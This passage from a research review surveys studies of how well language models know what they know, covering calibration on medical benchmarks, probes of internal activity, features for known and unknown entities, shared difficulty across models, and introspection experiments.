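| | Exam questions | Patient cases |
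|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol: accuracy | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol: average confidence | 97.3% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol: calibration error | 0.146 | 0.084 |
| GPT-6 Sol: AUROC | 0.801 | 0.768 |
| GPT-6 Sol without reasoning: AUROC | 0.818 | 0.728 |
| Jev: AUROC | 0.845 | 0.645 |

GPT-6 Sol was equally accurate on both, but on the cases its calibration was better and its discrimination slightly worse. Jev's discrimination fell much further. The direction matches the Atlas, but the comparison doesn't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. DiagnosisArena excludes cases that models found easy and bases its wrong options on errors that reasoning models had made, so a model should find its own mistakes there unusually hard to notice.

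According to *Medmarks* (2026), MetaMedQA adds ambiguous, unanswerable and fictional questions to a set written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and every question includes the options "None of the above" and "I don't know". Of its 1,373 questions, 1,096 have a correct medical option. The answer is "None of the above" for another 115 and "I don't know or cannot answer" for the remaining 162, including 100 about an organ that does not exist.

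GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly and chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions that called for it, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the unanswerable questions. About three quarters of its 237 errors were on questions without a correct medical option. Its poor calibration on the exam reflects how it handles flawed questions more than its medical knowledge.

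The low figure of 8.6% depends heavily on the prompt, which did not mention that some questions might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of these questions under the original standard prompt and for 44–52% when the prompt warned that some might be unanswerable. In *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose "I don't know" for 56.2%, but the model was also asked whether it needed more information, which may have worked as a hint.

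The scoring also counted "None of the above" as a mistake, even though it is a reasonable reply if no option can be right. Jev chose it for 38 of the 100 questions about the fictional organ. More importantly, nobody can answer these questions, so even a perfect score would not show that a model knows which medical facts it lacks.

Confidence ratings can be informative even when a model rarely declines to answer. GPT-5.5's ratings on MetaMedQA had an AUROC of 0.819, and *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports about 0.87 on a controlled set of clinical problems. In that study, leaving out information lowered the models' confidence by only about five points, not much more than the three-point effect of changing the prompt format.

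Calibration also varies within medicine. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was also highest for skin diseases and lowest for preventive medicine, so much of the difference in calibration would appear even if the models reported similarly high confidence in every specialty. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%) but worse calibrated (an error of 0.094 against 0.060).

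### Software security

In software security, a researcher can ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of code, explain how an attacker would use it, and then repair it. Most medical exams have no equivalent. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) used 100 vulnerable programs in this way in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*. They added multiple-choice questions, threat reports and course projects to cover all six categories of Bloom's taxonomy.

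They call the highest category at which a model stays reliable its knowledge boundary:

K(m) = max{lₖ : S(m, lⱼ) ≥ τ for every j ≤ k}

S(m, lⱼ) is model m's score in category lⱼ, from 0 to 1, and τ is the minimum passing score. A model reaches category lₖ only if it passes that category and every one before it. With τ at 0.8, GPT-5 mini reached "create", the highest category, while Llama 3.1 did not pass the first.

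A small change in score can move this boundary a long way. GPT-4o mini reached "evaluate", the fifth category, when its answers had little randomness. With more randomness, its combined score on the multiple-choice questions dropped from about 0.80 to 0.78, below the threshold for "remember", so it had no boundary. The categories also use different tasks and scoring methods, so the boundary does not show that one kind of thinking is harder than another.

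Siddiq and colleagues measured performance without asking the models to predict it, but one comparison is still relevant to self-knowledge. GPT-5 mini scored 4.90 out of 5 for identifying a vulnerability when told that the program contained one, and 4.08 when asked whether it did. It could apparently recognise some flaws that it did not report without the hint, much as GPT-4 did with the club cards. The hint made much less difference to the other four models.

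The team also collected 51 recurring misconceptions, such as treating MD5 as encryption. MD5 turns data into a short fingerprint that is not designed to be reversed, so a recipient could not use it to recover the original message. Misconceptions like this would be useful for testing a model's confidence, because an expert can check whether the model makes the same mistake when it states a concept, analyses code and proposes a repair.

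### Invented microbes

Researchers have strong reason to think a model lacks facts about something whose name they made up. *Gauge Knowledge* describes a test that uses the same few questions for each of many invented microbes, whose names vary in how realistic they sound. Each reply is classed as giving concrete details, hedging, or admitting to having no information.

Because only the name changes, a model can't spot the invented subjects from the wording, as it could in Know2Guess. But it could still do well by declining to answer whenever a name looks unfamiliar, even if it had learned something about the organism. Adding real but obscure microbes would show whether it does this. The most informative cases would pair two equally strange-sounding names, only one of which the model can answer questions about.

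### Local facts in Arabic

Researchers can use real but rarely mentioned facts instead of invented names. Kale did this on a small scale with Marathi questions about local news. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used far more facts, drawing 791,060 about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and writing a question about each in both Arabic and English. Five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answered every question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of a model's valid answers were correct, weakly known if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown otherwise.

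Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. These figures are somewhat too high because the automatic grader was wrong in 5–13% of cases, mostly by rejecting correct answers.

The models' answers rarely acknowledged these gaps. Without extended reasoning, Gemma 4 12B gave wrong answers to 90.3% of the Arabic questions and abstained on 1.1%. Llama 3.1 8B hedged on 51.5% of the facts it lacked when asked in Arabic, but on only 5.0% when asked in English. All five models hedged more in Arabic, so how often they hedged depended on the language as well as on what they had stored.

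Two of the models did, however, reason at greater length about Arabic facts they didn't know. Gemma 4 12B averaged 1,062 tokens of reasoning about unknown facts and 561 about known ones, and gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210. Qwen3.6 35B wrote about as much for both. The longer reasoning fits Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that effort ratings can help identify wrong answers, although they found effort less useful for recall than for reasoning.

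Extra reasoning rarely supplied the missing fact. When Aijaz and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, it wrote about 20 times as much, but the share of Arabic facts counted as known rose only from 11.5% to 16.1%. They also report that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. That figure is high largely by definition, since a fact that a model usually got right would not count as unknown.

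The models' internal activity gave a stronger signal. The team trained a simple classifier on this activity in three of the models, recorded just before they answered. It separated known facts from facts that the model never got right, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.95. The subject's popularity alone gave at most 0.60, so the classifier was not just detecting obscure topics. But it covered only these two extremes, and facts that a model gets right some of the time would be harder to classify.

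Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a system that samples one answer and continues only if that answer is correct. It cut Gemma 4 12B's wrong answers in Arabic from 90.3% to 1.6% of all questions. Because the system needs an answer key, a model could not use it on a new question, but it could help developers map a model's gaps in advance.

The paper's main conclusion is that models' gaps overlap more than their knowledge does. For pairs of models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both, while 16% to 61% of the facts known to at least one were known to both.

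However, large sets overlap a lot by chance. If two unrelated models each lacked a random 90% of the facts, both would lack 81% and at least one would lack 99%, giving an overlap of 0.82 (81/99). The models' overlap in unknown facts was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, compared with 5 to 12 times for known facts.

One model's gaps still help predict another's. When one model lacked a fact, a model from a different family also lacked it 76–99% of the time, which is 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's overall rate of missing facts. A model could therefore predict many of its own gaps in this domain from what models tend not to know.

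## Does a model's confidence describe the model or only the question?

Models share many gaps in their knowledge, so a model could rate its confidence fairly well just by judging how hard a question is for models in general. Good confidence ratings could also come from the model's own knowledge, or from how firmly it favours one answer. The table applies these three explanations to two models asked for the active ingredient of Zelvorin. Model A has memorised the leaflet and model B has not.

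| Explanation | What confidence reflects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Whether this model has the answer | High | Low |
| Shared difficulty | How often models in general get such questions right | Low, because the drug is obscure | Low, for the same reason |
| Answer consistency | How firmly the model favours one answer | High | Low if it wavers, high if it always gives the same wrong ingredient |

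A high AUROC is compatible with all three. Many questions are easy for nearly every model or hard for nearly every model, and a model that has learned a fact usually gives the same answer each time. The revealing cases are questions that one model can answer and another can't, and questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way.

### One difficulty scale for twenty models

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming. The models replied yes or no, and the researchers compared these replies with the models' results. One benchmark, SQuAD, normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, but the researchers left the passages out.

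Suppose all 20 models rank the questions from easiest to hardest in the same order and differ only in where they switch from yes to no. A cautious model might reply yes to the easiest 40%, and a bold one to the easiest 90%. They would disagree on half the questions, and the bold model would reply yes to all of those. Factor analysis infers hidden scales like this one from the replies. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting estimated how similar the two rankings must be to produce the observed replies, allowing for the different cut-offs. They then calculated how much of the overall pattern a single scale could explain.

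On SQuAD, one scale explained about 55% of the variation in confidence, far more than any other. One scale also dominated on the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro and on LegalBench, though less strongly. On the maths and programming benchmarks, the replies did not fit the method's assumptions well enough to support a conclusion.

Models also tend to succeed on the same questions, so sharing a confidence scale would not be a weakness if the scale matched the questions' real difficulty. On SQuAD, a question's place on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its place on a similar scale for correct answers. Much of this correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. On contested questions, where 10% to 90% of the models were correct and 10% to 90% were confident, the correlation was only 0.23. Some of this drop is expected, because removing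 the extremes lowers most correlations. But on the other five benchmarks, the correlation for contested questions was even lower, between −0.03 and 0.19.

Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs. If Claude is confident about a question and Gemini is not, Claude should be more likely to get it right. Their score is 1 if the more confident model always does better, −1 if it always does worse, and 0 if confidence makes no difference. The average was 0.04 on SQuAD and 0.07 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

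Even these small scores can arise without any knowledge of particular questions. A weak model that always replies "no" will look well calibrated next to a strong model that always replies "yes". When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. They conclude that Claude's self-assessments are as likely to describe Gemini's performance as Claude's own.

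The exception on MATH came from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model. In the other pairs, where both or neither were, confidence did not significantly predict which model would succeed. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it and based their reply on the result. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model has already used the ability it was supposed to assess. The reply may still be useful, but it can take as much work as an answer, so it doesn't help a user decide whether an attempt is worthwhile.

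### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of confidence, because a model that is 55% confident and one that is 95% confident may both answer yes. The paired comparison depends on such differences, so the near-zero scores may understate what the models could report.

For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked a typical model the same yes-or-no questions 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a graded rating. The table compares the AUROC of these ratings with the AUROCs of the average reply of all the models and of a simple classifier. The classifier looked for features such as hedging words in the question and in the model's reasoning about whether it could answer.

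| Benchmark | Model | Own ratings | All models' average | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

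In six of the seven rows, the models' average rating predicted a model's success better than its own ratings did. This supports the idea that models find the same questions difficult, although averaging also removes noise in individual models' ratings. The classifier beat the model's own ratings in four rows, so the reasoning sometimes contained useful information that the final yes or no did not reflect. But the classifier had learned from graded answers, which the models had not seen, and some of its information came from the question. On LegalBench, the question text alone gave an AUROC of 0.662.

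A model's stated confidence can also miss information inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether an answer will be correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the same models' stated confidence was near chance.

But a successful probe may only be detecting how hard a question is for models in general. A better test is whether a model predicts its own success better than other models do. The evidence from Kadavath and colleagues' two models was mixed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage after training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did.

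### What models learn when they train to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Some of the rise may come from a change of format, because the untrained models wrote a number, while a probe supplied the trained models' estimates.

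They then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or answer consistency. Accuracy here is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 when the spread is even and 1 when a single option gets all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

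On medical topics that were not in its training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, even on the many questions where its accuracy was close to zero.

The pattern reversed in arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions: confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Outside the training topics, their confidence therefore didn't reveal the errors they made consistently, such as the misconceptions that Fang and Tang describe.

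Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency first-person self-assessment, because it uses information about the model's own answers. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, like that of an observer who has seen the model's results on similar questions. The models learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy. A probe could also track consistency using activity from halfway through the network, so it was probably not just copying the final answer probabilities.

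However, a model's consistency also partly reflects the question. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave models seven versions of each competition maths problem, all with the same meaning. The less a model's answers agreed, the more of the other models failed the problem, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 on two sets of problems. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved an equation involving a complex number but gave the right answer to only two of the seven versions, and three quarters of the other models got the original problem wrong.

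The relationship held even among problems the model had solved, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.55. If a model's confidence tracks only its own consistency, it will therefore still seem to reflect which problems are hard for everyone. This complicates Moran and Whiting's result, because 20 models could share a difficulty scale even if each were responding to its own uncertainty.

### Familiar names

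Some researchers look for the signal inside the model and then change it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They tested small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

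One component was active mainly on known names, such as LeBron James, and another mainly on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. Both patterns held across all four kinds of name. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening it could also make the model decline questions about a famous player. Removing the component made the model refuse much less often. Strengthening the "known" component could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

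The "unknown" component also weakened attention from later parts of the network to the name. Retrieving facts about the name depends on that attention, so the component affected recall as well as the decision to decline.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of components pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" components that suppress this default, while an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, does not. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components for a question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

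This mechanism can fail without interference if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The full paper, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gives the example of Claude inventing a paper by an author whose name it recognised. The full paper also cautions that the model may be guessing what it is likely to know from the names in the question. Famous names are also familiar to most models, so these experiments alone don't show whether the signal reflects what this particular model knows or how hard the question is for most models. They do show that an internal signal can control whether a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues add that the signal may be specific to recalling facts.

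### Questions that nobody can answer

Probes can also detect unanswerable questions, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because such questions are unanswerable for every model.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes for one kind of unanswerable question work on other kinds, using six open models and six sets of questions. Two sets contained maths problems with missing information, two contained questions about passages that did not include the answer, and two contained questions about things nobody knows.

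| The probe learned from | It then had to judge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One set of maths problems | The other set of maths problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| One set of passages | The other set of passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware's questions about things nobody knows | Maths problems from the SUM benchmark | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes transferred well when the questions were unanswerable for the same reason. The failure in the last row might mean that models represent "nobody knows this" differently from "something is missing". But a classifier using only the words of the questions had an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware, so the probe may have learned the style of the questions. After the researchers removed the part of the internal activity that the words could predict, transfer to the maths problems improved, passing 0.65 in three of the six models. The researchers leave open whether models represent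 the two kinds of unanswerable question separately.

The probes also failed in conversations where a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. In 74–98% of these conversations, they indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on such conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages.

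A model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a probe can read from it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* about probes that detect whether a passage contains an answer. They also distinguish this from predicting whether the model will answer correctly, since a model can misread a passage that contains everything it needs.

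### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best-known evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. They trained models to predict details of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without producing the reply first. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, both models should predict that behaviour equally well.

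| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Prediction by Llama 3.1 70B | Prediction by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than other models did, so general ability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

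Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its reply and then reads off the requested detail. This would explain why the models failed to predict details of longer replies, such as the tone of a film review, which they couldn't work out in full internally. It also limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. A model that can predict that it would answer "Saturn", and how firmly, has a measure of the answer's consistency but not of its correctness.

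The advantage may exist for the simpler reason that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this similarity, and no additional advantage remained, according to the summary of the dispute in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model given a record of its own past behaviour predicted itself less well than an outside model given the same record. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations by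 different models did, even stronger models. These experiments test knowledge of behaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model knows which of its answers are correct.

### Recall and reasoning

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested correctness directly and separated factual questions from maths. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activity as it read the question, and the others used the activity of different models reading the same question.

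On the full sets of questions, other models' activity usually predicted a model's success as well as its own activity did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a sign that one would succeed was also a good sign for the other. The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that only one of the two models got right. There, probes on a model's own activity did better on the factual questions for all three models, but had no consistent advantage in maths. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a memory.

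The advantage was small. In a version that also included a 32-billion-parameter model, it was between 0.03 and 0.08 in AUROC for the three smaller models at the best layer. The reported figures imply that probes on a model's own activity scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these contested questions, where chance is 0.5. A yes-or-no reply could easily fail to show such a weak signal, which may be why Moran and Whiting found no sign of it.

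For recalled answers, confidence ratings are accurate mostly because they reflect how hard a question is for models in general. The consistency of a model's answers probably also contributes, especially on unfamiliar topics, and the model's own memory contributes a little. Most of the probe experiments used small models, so they don't prove that larger models have equally little information about themselves.

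On reasoning questions, a model's confidence before it attempts an answer is best explained by how hard the question is for all models. The structure of a maths problem gives every model similar clues about its difficulty, and no model can work through a long solution internally before writing. Once a model starts writing, its confidence can also draw on the attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this using the first 48 tokens of a model's answers, before the model had stated a result. A probe on the model's internal activity predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that used the words of the question and those 48 tokens. But the probe did not beat a language model trained to judge the same text, so much of the information it used may have been available in the text.
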